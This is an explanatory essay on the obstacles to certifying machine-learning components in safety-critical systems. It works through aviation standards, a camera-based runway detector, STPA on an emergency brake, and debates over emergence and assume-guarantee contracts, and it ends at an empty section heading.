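# Why systems engineering struggles to certify machine-learning components

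## How safety-critical systems are approved, and what machine learning changes

Systems engineering is the discipline of taking a complicated technical system from the first statement of a need through design, building, testing and operation to retirement. Its procedures are strictest for safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Examples include aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and ventilators. Many of these systems need certification, a formal finding by an authority or an accredited body that the system meets the rules for its use. This approach has worked well in aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, and at that rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal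 accident.

Manufacturers now want to use machine learning in such systems, often for tasks like recognising objects in camera images, where nobody has managed to write adequate rules by hand. A machine-learning component is one or more trained models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, that engineers treat as a single part. Its behaviour comes from data, but the approval process was developed for behaviour that people specify in writing. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers disagree about how much of that process can be kept.

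A certified system may still carry some risk. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates for that use. Engineers need assurance, which is justified confidence that the system has the property they claim for it. Most of the steps below exist to produce it.

### The V-model, followed through one example

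Engineers usually draw the development process as a letter V. They start at the top of the left arm by turning needs into system requirements, then divide those requirements among the parts and design each part in detail. They build the parts at the bottom, then move up the right arm, testing the parts, the assembled subsystems, and finally the whole system. Each level of testing corresponds to the specification at the same height on the left. The process is meant to catch mistakes early, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found in the requirements.

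One example is a camera-based runway detector, which Cappi, Cohen and colleagues specified in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) to try out the certification rules that aviation is now drafting. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the runway during landing, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from the image. The group, from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and several French research bodies, intended it for future aircraft with a single pilot on board, who may not be able to handle every landing task alone.

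The work starts from a concept of operations (ConOps), a document that describes, from the users' perspective, what a system is for, who does what, and under which conditions and limits. For the landing system, the ConOps would include which approaches the pilot may use the system on and who takes over when it produces no output.

Specialists use the ConOps to derive the operational domain, the conditions under which the whole system has to work. Car makers call this the operational design domain. Cappi and colleagues built theirs around a "generic landing approach cone", which specifies the aircraft's position and attitude with six quantities. Distances are measured to the aiming point, a spot on the runway 300 metres beyond its threshold.

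| Quantity | Meaning | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line down to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Offset to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Nose to the left or right of the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
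| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Bank of the wings | −10° to 10° |

The resulting system requirement is that the system must permit the landing as long as the aircraft is inside the cone. A real programme would add figures for accuracy and tolerable failures.

The next step is allocation, which divides the job among parts. In this design, a trained object detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside that box, and a third computes the aircraft's position from the corners without any machine learning. Each stage needs its own stated function and performance figures, and together these must meet the system's requirements. Cappi and colleagues call deriving those figures "non trivial" and do not address it.

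The detector also needs a component ODD, the finer set of conditions and input ranges for which engineers design the machine-learning component. Guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines an operational domain for the system and a separate operational design domain for the component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, treats these two domains and the ConOps as the central definitions of EASA's approach. Translating the system's domain into the component's takes work because the detector's input is an array of pixels. "Mist" has to become a range of contrast and brightness, and the approach cone has to become a set of places where the runway's corners can appear in the image, which engineers calculate by projecting the three-dimensional scene through a camera model.

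Information flows back up the V as well. An object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the pilot means to land on, so Cappi and colleagues narrowed the domain to approaches where only one runway qualifies. They also required standard painted markings and a runway fully visible in the image. This last condition shortens the cone, because at 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the aiming point, the aircraft has already crossed the threshold and the near end of the runway is behind the camera. The fourth condition was clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which generated most of their images, could not simulate bad weather or a realistic night. They later added a second image generator that removed this limit, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still defines the detector's domain by the same four conditions.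 Anyone who approves such a system has to notice when a limit on its use comes from the available data rather than the pilot's need.

At the bottom of the V, the developers train the detector and write the surrounding software. On the right arm, they test the detector on images not used in its training, join it to the other stages and the real camera, check the computed positions, and finally fly approaches with the complete aircraft. The authority examines the accumulated evidence. In the United States, airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended functions "under all foreseeable operating conditions". AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), a study by an aerospace research consortium based at Texas A&M University, notes that for a system that depends on perception, these conditions can be infinite in number, including rain, icing, dust, changing light and ageing sensors, so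 applicants may have to put bounds on them.

### Deciding how much rigour a part needs

In this process, verification checks that a thing meets its written requirements, while validation checks that the requirements, and the thing built to them, serve the real need. If the specification says that the detector's box must contain the whole runway with a certain margin of pixels, engineers verify the detector by measuring boxes. They validate it by asking whether such a box lets a pilot land safely at the airports where the airline flies, which it may not do even if the detector meets the specification. Machine-learning practitioners use "validation set" to mean data that helps them choose among candidate models, and AVSI warns readers not to confuse this with validation in the engineering sense.

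How much checking a part needs depends on what happens when it fails. Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which in aviation follows a recommended practice called ARP4761. They list the system's functions and ask what each failure would do. If the landing system gives no position and the pilot notices, the pilot's workload increases, but a wrong position that nobody notices a few seconds from the ground could destroy the aircraft. Fault tree analysis then works downwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the failure of a single part. Engineers also use common cause analysis to find any single event that could disable several supposedly independent parts at once.

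The result is an assurance level for each function. ARP4754, the recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems, defines five levels. Level A applies where failure would be catastrophic, level D is the least strict that still carries design-assurance objectives, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety. Engineers use each function's level, along with any redundancy in the design, to assign levels to the software and hardware items that carry out the function. The standards DO-178C, for software, and DO-254, for electronic hardware, set out the work each level requires.

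Software differs from hardware in this analysis. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit breaks, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate an average probability of failure per flight hour. AVSI explains that the assessment includes no reliability figure for software. It rests instead on the unstated premise that if developers follow the process for the assigned level, no design error that matters to the hazard will remain. The assessment therefore depends on the process being able to find such errors.

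Approval relies heavily on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability means that developers can follow each requirement down to its design, code and tests, and can follow each line of code back up to a requirement. Structural coverage analysis records which parts of the code the tests have run. Suppose the code sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 200 feet and no runway is in view. If every test shows a runway, the warning line never runs, and the analysis exposes the gap. Either the tests have missed a requirement, or the code contains something that isn't in the requirements. According to AVSI, traceability and structural coverage together support the claims that the software does what its developers intended and that it does nothing else.

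### How a model learns, and why its weights lead nowhere

A neural network, the kind of model at issue in most of this debate, is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers a₁ to aₙ from the previous layer by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b). A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The runway detector takes the pixels of an image as input and outputs the coordinates of a box.

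Before training, the network's weights have arbitrary values, so it places its boxes arbitrarily. To train it, people supply images with the correct boxes, and a loss function L measures how far the network's boxes are from them. For every weight w, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The new value is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over the training images many times, adjusting millions or even billions of weights. Developers normally split the data into three portions, one for training, one for choosing among candidate models, and a test set that they hold back until the end.

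Traceability breaks down because nobody chooses the individual weights. An engineer can print out every weight in the detector and still find none that stands for "painted threshold stripes" or "must ignore the taxiway". The whole training set influences each weight, which typically contributes to a great many answers. AVSI notes that the weights and connections are perfectly extractable but do not describe the intended behaviour. The detector has nothing equivalent to the readable lines of code that let a reviewer trace a requirement to its implementation in ordinary software.

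The requirement itself is also difficult to write. People can easily recognise a runway or a pedestrian but specify the task badly, so the examples in the dataset end up supplying much of the specification. AVSI judged in 2020 that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs the component will receive.

A trained model is only useful if it generalises, meaning it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. The National Academies stress that even a network with zero loss on its training images may err on new ones. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that are violated in practice, such as that new inputs come from the same source as the old. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Snow or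 a scratched lens can cause it. The runway dataset also has a small shift. Cappi and colleagues used synthetic images for training and added footage of real landings to the test set. In the real images, the runway sits slightly further towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpit. They left a full comparison of synthetic and real images to future work.

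Errors can also appear without any visible change in conditions. In a well-known demonstration that the National Academies reproduce, adding a pattern too faint for people to see makes an image classifier label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich. More ordinary confusions matter at least as much for landing. Cappi and colleagues observe that from a distance a stretch of motorway has much the same shape as a runway, and the markings that distinguish them are too small to see.

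According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while methods for conventional safety-critical software support failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They consider the difference "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because ImageNet errors are measured per image, while failure rates are measured over time, in a system that may combine many images with other sensors. But it shows why engineers cannot simply apply to machine learning the premise that a disciplined process leaves no significant errors, since a machine-learning component that meets its specification will still be wrong some of the time.

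### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage does not show whether a neural network has been tested thoroughly. The code that runs the network is mostly loops that multiply, add and apply the function f. It contains few of the "if this, then that" branches that make ordinary software behave differently from case to case, so the same instructions run whether the image shows a runway, a motorway or fog. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer draw on their experience at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace to conclude that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a developer can reach 100 percent coverage with one test case.

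A coverage tool would still report a correct figure, but that figure would no longer distinguish a thorough set of tests from a careless one. This most weakens the claim that the software does nothing unintended. In conventional code, unintended functions tend to be in lines that the tests never run. But the detector uses the same weights and instructions when it mistakes a motorway for a runway as when it finds a real one, so even complete coverage would not reveal its tendency to make that mistake.

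Coverage analysis still works for the rest of the landing system, including the code that prepares the images and the geometry in the third stage, because these are ordinary software. AVSI therefore describes the current guidance as necessary but insufficient, meaning that developers should still follow it wherever it applies but need something more for what the network has learned.

### How aviation reached this finding

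Doubts of this kind could have remained a complaint from outside. In aviation the industry and its regulators wrote them down together. AVSI's project AFE 87 included Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Honeywell and Thales, along with the FAA and NASA. Its members reviewed more than 150 papers and found plenty of work on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. They listed eight problems for certification:

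- DO-178C and DO-254 contain no guidance for machine-learning algorithms, and some of their objectives may be impossible to meet.
- Claims that a system will repeat its behaviour are hard to trust when nobody fully understands its internal states.
- Developers may not be able to gather enough training data for emergencies and other rare conditions.
- Recorded data has to represent the system's whole range of operation, and simulators need qualification before anyone relies on their output.
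- Cameras, radar and similar sensors perform worse in snow, fog or poor light, and they degrade with age.
- Traceability and coverage analysis cannot rule out unintended functions.
- Slight changes to an input can produce unexpected errors, and automatic methods for proving their absence are limited. One leading method coped with a collision-avoidance network of 300 hidden neurons, far smaller than networks that process images.
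- A model with an inherent error rate will periodically fail to do its job.

Some items on the list have held up better than others. On repeatability, Bezzecchi and colleagues respond that a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. They see a difficulty instead in its logic, which comes from correlations in data rather than requirements that people wrote. AVSI also identified a problem with redundancy. Aircraft designers often run the same software on several computers, which protects against a computer failure but assumes the software is correct. If the software is a network that misreads a runway, all the copies will misread it together.

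A wider group then took up the matter. In 2019 SAE International, which publishes the ARP standards, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. It produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns" and numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE International gives its purpose as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's concerns were that:

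- current standards do not address specifications that come from data, or the uncertainty that comes with them;
- development from data upsets the usual capture and tracing of requirements;
- gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour;
- conventional checks have trouble predicting or detecting such behaviour;
- designers and users may be unable to explain what a model does; and
- probabilistic components have to work alongside deterministic ones.

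SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, states that people make conventional designs for other people to read and audit, but no one can directly understand the design inside a trained model.

Both the FAA and EASA endorsed these concerns, so there is little dispute in aviation that the old standards are not enough on their own. The committee's new standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. The first issue of the standard will go no higher than level C, and EASA will not at first accept machine-learning components that contain items at level A or B. A landing system whose undetected error could destroy an aircraft might well fall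 outside both limits.

Those who accept the diagnosis still disagree about the remedy, and partly about where trustworthiness lies, meaning the degree to which a system deserves reliance for a stated use. One view is that trustworthiness is an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and surroundings and which no part has alone, and that engineers must therefore establish it for the whole system. A second approach is to extend the lifecycle to cover learning, through a "W-shaped" process. A third is to judge the finished model, whatever process produced it, and a fourth is to contain the model with independent safeguards. The fifth is to rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its owners keep up to date while the system is in operation. All five can be tested against three disputed questions: whether anyone can write down the operating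 conditions completely, whether engineers can check requirements and data against the real need, and how much testing would establish an acceptable failure rate.

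## The case that trustworthiness belongs to the whole system

Engineers who regard trustworthiness as an emergent property of the whole system hold that certifying a component cannot establish it. On this view, nobody can measure the safety of the runway detector by itself, because a misplaced box is harmless if the pilot notices it in time but may be fatal if the autopilot follows it to the ground. The argument is older than machine learning and draws on accidents in which every part worked as specified.

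### Accidents without a failed part

Engineers usually handle complexity by splitting a system into parts, analysing each part alone, and combining the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out when this works. Each part has to operate independently and behave the same alone as it does in the whole. There can be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine interactions one pair of parts at a time. Safety often does not meet these conditions, unlike weight, which engineers can find by weighing an aircraft's parts separately and adding up the figures.

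One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to stop its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, and the software had followed its requirements.

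In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) finds the same pattern in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. While operators were warming up a reactor, an unforeseen chemical reaction produced gas. A protection system closed the route to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded even though the protection devices had worked as designed.

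Leveson, an engineer at MIT, concludes that safety is a problem of control more than of failure. A system stays safe as long as its controllers enforce constraints such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller can be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Each acts on a process model, which is a model of the current state of whatever it controls, and updates it from feedback. Accidents can happen when the process model is wrong or when the rule for acting on it is flawed. At Moerdijk, the designers and the operators believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they used for warming.

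Software fits this account well because it does not wear out. According to Leveson, most losses that involve software result from errors in the requirements, where the program does what its developers intended but is still unsafe. Her objection that current certification assumes losses come from component failures is somewhat too strong for aviation, where the rules give software no failure rate and already call for an analysis of common causes. But it does apply to any plan to approve a learned component on its error rate. An error rate counts only outputs that differ from the labels, so it leaves out correct outputs that arrive too late or that a pilot misreads. It also counts all misses equally, whether the rest of the system would absorb them or they would cause a crash.

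### STPA on an emergency brake

Leveson turned this theory into a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts can start it while they are still writing the concept of operations, before a detailed design exists. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies an extended version to automatic emergency braking in which a neural network decides when to brake. The network uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and its training algorithm favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. A simplified analysis of such a brake, following the four steps in the handbook, would go like this.

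The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here are injury to people, damage to the car and damage to things around it. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One hazard is that the car is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the car must always stay at least its stopping distance from obstacles. The handbook warns against entries like "brake failure", because naming a component this early narrows the search.

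Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The learned controller sends commands to the brakes, and sensors send back the car's speed and distance from obstacles. The driver is above the controller in the diagram and can brake, switch the system off and see its warnings.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then examine each command for the four ways in which it can create a hazard.

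| How the command is unsafe | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking when a pedestrian steps into the road |
| The controller gives it | Hard braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts after the last point at which the car could stop |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the car is still closing on the obstacle |

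Every entry has to include a context, because whether braking is safe depends on the situation. This is a simple example of the emergence argument, since the same output from the same component can prevent an accident or cause one.

Finally, the analysts identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. For example, a slow sensor could delay braking, or worn brakes could respond weakly to a timely command. With a learned controller, the cause may also lie in training. The simulator may have contained only dry roads, or the reward may have penalised hard braking so heavily that the network learned to brake late. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as including wet roads in training.

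Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation, and all 31 treated the learned model as a single block. Qi and colleagues consider this inadequate because a learned error may originate in the data, the training or the network's architecture, and engineers cannot fully diagnose such causes by watching failures in use. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the network. *RL-STPA* (2026) makes a similar adjustment, on the grounds that the standard steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a trained controller.

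Some evidence suggests that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss. Leveson regards a study at a fertiliser plant as the most scientific comparison so far. An expert team using HAZOP, an established method that searches for deviations from normal operation, generated 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers considered such gaps the most significant difference between this team's results and those of a separate STPA team. The study covers one system at one plant, is reported by STPA's inventor, and concerns only finding hazards. STPA can establish that the controller must never brake too late, but someone still has to show that a particular trained network complies.

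### Two detectors that miss the same obstacles

Scores for separate components can mislead. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and brakes if either reports an obstacle. Each detector misses 1 percent of obstacles, and the car fails to react only when both miss the same one. If the misses are independent, this happens for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of obstacles, or 0.01 percent.

If the misses are correlated, the rate is higher. With a miss rate p for each detector and a correlation ρ between their misses, both miss together with probability

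p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3 this gives 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31 percent. The car now overlooks about thirty times as many obstacles as it would if the detectors failed independently, although each detector still misses only 1 percent. Even a correlation of 0.01 would roughly double the rate for independent detectors.

Ordinary conditions such as fog can produce correlations of this size. Suppose that one obstacle in fifty appears in fog, that each detector misses 39 percent of obstacles in fog but only 0.22 percent in clear air, and that the two detectors err independently within each condition. Overall, each still misses about 1 percent, but the correlation is about 0.3, because a miss by one detector usually means that there is fog, which makes a miss by the other far more likely. Similar training data or cameras with the same weaknesses could have the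 same effect.

Testing each detector separately on its own images cannot show how often both miss the same obstacle, no matter how many images are used. Engineers have to run both detectors on the same obstacles, in realistic proportions of fog and clear air, and count how often both miss. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more broadly that overall benchmark scores give limited evidence about whether a system meets its operational requirements, especially when failures emerge across perception, planning and control.

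### Whether the tested behaviour lasts

Some systems theorists also argue that learning undermines conventional verification and validation, which assume that a system will go on behaving as it did in tests before approval. A system that learns changes its own behaviour during its life, so after three years in service it would no longer be the system that was tested. These theorists conclude that adding more tests of the existing kind would not help, and that the whole approach to verification and validation has to change. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) applies the same reasoning to mathematical proof. A proof relies on knowledge about the system and its environment, and if that knowledge changes at run time, verification at the design stage is likely to be insufficient.

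The argument applies fully only to models that keep learning in use. The runway detector would not keep learning if its developers fixed its weights before installation. A network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same input for as long as the hardware works, and in that narrow sense its behaviour is more stable than a pump's.

A frozen detector keeps the same relation between pixels and boxes, but safety depends on how those boxes relate to real runways. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that distribution shift can therefore degrade a frozen model's behaviour even when nobody has altered the system. For example, the detector's error rate would change if an airport repainted its markings or an airline started flying to places with different terrain.

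This weaker form of the argument also applies to systems that contain no machine learning. At Moerdijk, scientists originally showed that the catalyst did not react with the warming liquid, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its environment, and wants companies to record the assumptions behind a design and watch for signs that they no longer hold. For a frozen model, the preserved-behaviour argument supports stricter management of change and a fresh assessment whenever developers retrain the network, but it does not show that testing before approval is useless.

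### Starting from how the car should behave

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, also begin with the whole system, but they attribute less of the difficulty to machine learning. They work at TU Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has remarked that machine learning "breaks the Vee". In their view the open world breaks it too, because a car in city traffic will meet situations its developers did not foresee, whether its software was trained or uses handwritten rules. They restrict their analysis to models trained before deployment and regard learning during operation as a separate kind of problem.

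Their remedy is to analyse behaviour before deciding how to build the system. Engineers collect the needs of users and society, including traffic law, and derive use cases and operating conditions from them. They then ask which behaviour would be dangerous in each scenario and define the competencies the vehicle needs. They ask what the learned parts must contribute only after these steps.

The group illustrates this with a hypothetical pedestrian who is about to step out from between two parked cars. The dangerous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysis reveals a gap in the specification, which omitted hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. The engineers therefore add a competency, responding to hidden road users, and derive from it a requirement that the training data contain labelled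 hidden areas.

A detector could find every visible pedestrian and the car would still be dangerous on this street. Part of the solution may not involve the detector, since the car could drive more slowly past parked vehicles. This is good evidence that component scores don't fully measure the system's safety. The new requirement determines what the training data should contain, but the example doesn't take the hardest step, which is to determine how often the trained model may be wrong. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that the link from system-level safety measures to performance measures for the learned parts still needs research. ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, requires this link but gives no specific method for making it.

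### What a passed test can show

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) examines what testing can prove about these systems. A test can refute a claim by producing a counterexample, but a finite number of passed tests cannot prove that the claim always holds. This is also true of ordinary software, but engineers can often supplement those tests with a mathematical proof based on how the program executes. Proofs about neural networks have so far covered restricted properties, such as an output staying the same under small, specified changes to the input. Sifakis argues that these proofs do not establish the system-level properties on which trustworthiness depends.

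Testers usually save effort by concentrating on the hardest cases. If a car copes with a crowded junction, they assume it will cope with the same junction in lighter traffic. Sifakis calls this a monotonicity assumption and reports that it fails in simulation experiments with AI driving systems, which can handle a complex scenario and then fail in an easier one. Examiners who pass a learner driver after a short drive similarly assume that the learner understands traffic rules and other people's intentions. Sifakis argues that the same drive gives no such assurance about an AI system.

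Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer. For what Sifakis calls a technical system, a formula can determine this, as when a controller turns a measured distance into a speed. For a non-technical system, such as a chatbot, a person often has to interpret the output. Sifakis classes self-driving cars as technical. A camera-based detector inside the car is harder to classify, since the right box around a half-hidden pedestrian depends on someone's labelling. A practical reason for testing the whole vehicle is that whether it hit the pedestrian doesn't depend on that labelling.

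Even a whole vehicle may be too small a unit to certify. Sifakis describes a fleet of robotaxis that blocked an intersection for hours. Each car was following its programmed logic, and no single car could clear the jam. He expects systems of many autonomous agents to have undesirable emergent properties even if engineers have shown that each agent is safe.

This example is awkward for anyone who claims that only the whole can be trustworthy, because a complete car is also a component of the traffic. Leveson and Thomas accept that the analyst chooses the boundary of a system, and they recommend including whatever the designers can partly control. Testing a larger system also means covering more situations. Sifakis points out that road layouts, surrounding vehicles and weather already combine into an enormous number of scenarios, with no accepted measure of how many of them a set of tests has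 covered. The emergence argument gives good reasons to seek evidence about the whole system, but that evidence is still hard to obtain.

### Emergence or ignorance

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspects that "emergence" in this context is "more glitter than substance". He traces unexpected failures to ignorance about what people will require of the finished system, what each component can do, or how the components interact. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until a modeller adds the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake, which makes jams an ordinary consequence of the model.

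In a typical case Rushby describes, engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When they join all three, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disrupts the interaction between A and B. P no longer holds, even though A and B behave correctly and C does everything Q requires. Rushby says this is why the FAA certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. He therefore doubts the explanation but agrees that approving components separately is not enough to certify the whole system.

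The two detectors fit Rushby's account, because simple arithmetic gives their joint miss rate once someone has measured the correlation. Steven Holt, a technical fellow at Boeing, takes the opposite position in *Dealing with Emergence in Model Based Engineering* (2024). He distinguishes emergence that designers intend and largely predict from "strong emergence", which analysis alone cannot reveal in advance. His example is the F-15 fighter, which could fly with its nose at a steeper angle to the airflow than earlier aircraft. At these angles, swirling air struck the vertical tail surfaces with unexpected force, and they soon developed fatigue cracks. Rushby could reply that the designers were ignorant of an interaction that engineers now understand. Evidence can't easily settle the disagreement, because every surprise has an explanation afterwards, but the two positions lead to different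 expectations about how much improvements in analysis can help.

If ignorance is the cause, engineers can try to reduce it or limit its effects. Rushby proposes strict partitions, so that one program cannot write into another's memory, and runtime monitors, which watch components and shut them down when they misbehave. He hopes that these defences would let the properties of components combine reasonably safely. For this to work with a learned component, engineers would need to know its possible behaviours, or at least be able to limit the harm they do. Partitions work as well for a neural network as for any other program, but they do not stop a misplaced runway box, because it travels along the pathway that the designers intended. Nobody has a complete list of the images that would produce such an error.

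### Testing the learned part as a subsystem

Laura Pullum gives a more conventional reply in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, part of the *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SEBoK), a reference work for the profession. Pullum explains that engineers treat the AI element as a subsystem and check both it and its interfaces with the rest of the system, as they would for any other part. The definitions of verification and validation stay the same. This contradicts Leveson less directly than it may seem, because Pullum claims that work on the component produces useful evidence, not that it makes further checks on the system unnecessary.

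A test of the subsystem supports a claim about the system only if the component's specification reflects what the system requires from it and the test data cover the conditions of use. Pullum herself describes these conditions as difficult to meet. The engineers in a survey she cites complained of much the same problems as the aviation industry had listed, including that nobody can clearly define the right output for each input. Pullum also notes that there are no strong guarantees about when a dataset is large enough, and no clear best practice for measuring coverage.

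Checking the interfaces would confirm that each detector sends its reports in the right format and on time, but it would not show that both detectors miss obstacles in fog. To catch this, subsystem testers have to record which obstacles each detector misses, as well as the percentage, under conditions that can be matched between the two. Engineers can do that, but someone looking at the whole system must first notice that it matters when both detectors miss the same obstacle.

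### Deriving system properties from component promises

The most ambitious reply is to grant that interactions matter and specify them in assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. If a braking unit guarantees property P under assumption A, and a detector guarantees A, then the two together guarantee P. Engineers can prove the two guarantees separately, without analysing the combined system. In Rushby's three-component case, the contract between the first two components would have to include what they assume about the third, which should reveal the missing interaction.

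Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. It covers about 7 metres before the brakes act and 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14 metres while braking, or 21 metres in total. The contracts could be as follows:

- The braking unit assumes that it receives a report of every stationary obstacle while the obstacle is still at least 25 metres ahead. It guarantees that the car stops in time.
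- The detector assumes daylight and a clean lens. It guarantees to report every stationary obstacle while it is still at least 25 metres ahead.

So in daylight and with a clean lens, the car does not hit a stationary obstacle. The calculation also works in reverse. An engineer who knows the car's speed and brakes can work out that the detector must find an obstacle by the time it is 25 metres away, so a detector that misses it at 80 metres but finds it at 40 is good enough. In simple cases, this provides the link from system safety to component performance that Nolte and colleagues found missing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses how to produce such assumptions for systems with learned parts.

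The difficulty is that the contract guarantees the detector will report every obstacle. If the detector misses 1 percent of obstacles, its contract can guarantee only 99 percent, and the guarantee derived from it is correspondingly weaker. Adding a second detector with the same contract does not improve the derived guarantee. If each detector misses at most 1 percent, the rate at which both miss the same obstacle could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent, so the lowest limit an engineer can guarantee is still 1 percent. To reach 0.01 percent, the contracts must also guarantee that the misses are independent, which nobody can verify by examining one detector. The method can therefore express what the whole-system argument requires, but only by adding a statement about the combination of detectors.

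Researchers are still adapting contracts to learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a research agenda in which contracts, interfaces and specifications become the basis for testing whole systems. Pullum lists reasoning about combined components with incomplete specifications as an open challenge. To write a contract, engineers must state the component's assumptions in terms they can check, which is easier for a clean lens than for "scenes similar to the training data". The guarantee must also hold for every input that satisfies those assumptions, including untested ones. If engineers can offer only a measured error rate, the contract must also assume that the mix of scenes in service matches the mix in the test, because the same detector will have a higher error rate for an airline or a car owner who operates in more fog.

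## The case for extending the lifecycle to cover learning

A contract for a learned component has to guarantee how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tested, and that guarantee needs evidence. Many aviation engineers believe the existing lifecycle can produce this evidence if it is extended to cover learning. They would keep the hazard analysis, the assurance levels and the V-model for everything specified in writing. For the trained model, they would add planned checks on the data, the training and the result, which EASA calls learning assurance. The aim is adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles new inputs.

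The view is plausible because, although nobody chooses the runway detector's weights, people choose the images, write the labelling rules, pick the size of the network and decide when to stop training. A reviewer can look for mistakes in those decisions, much as they would in a requirement. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

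### From a V to a W

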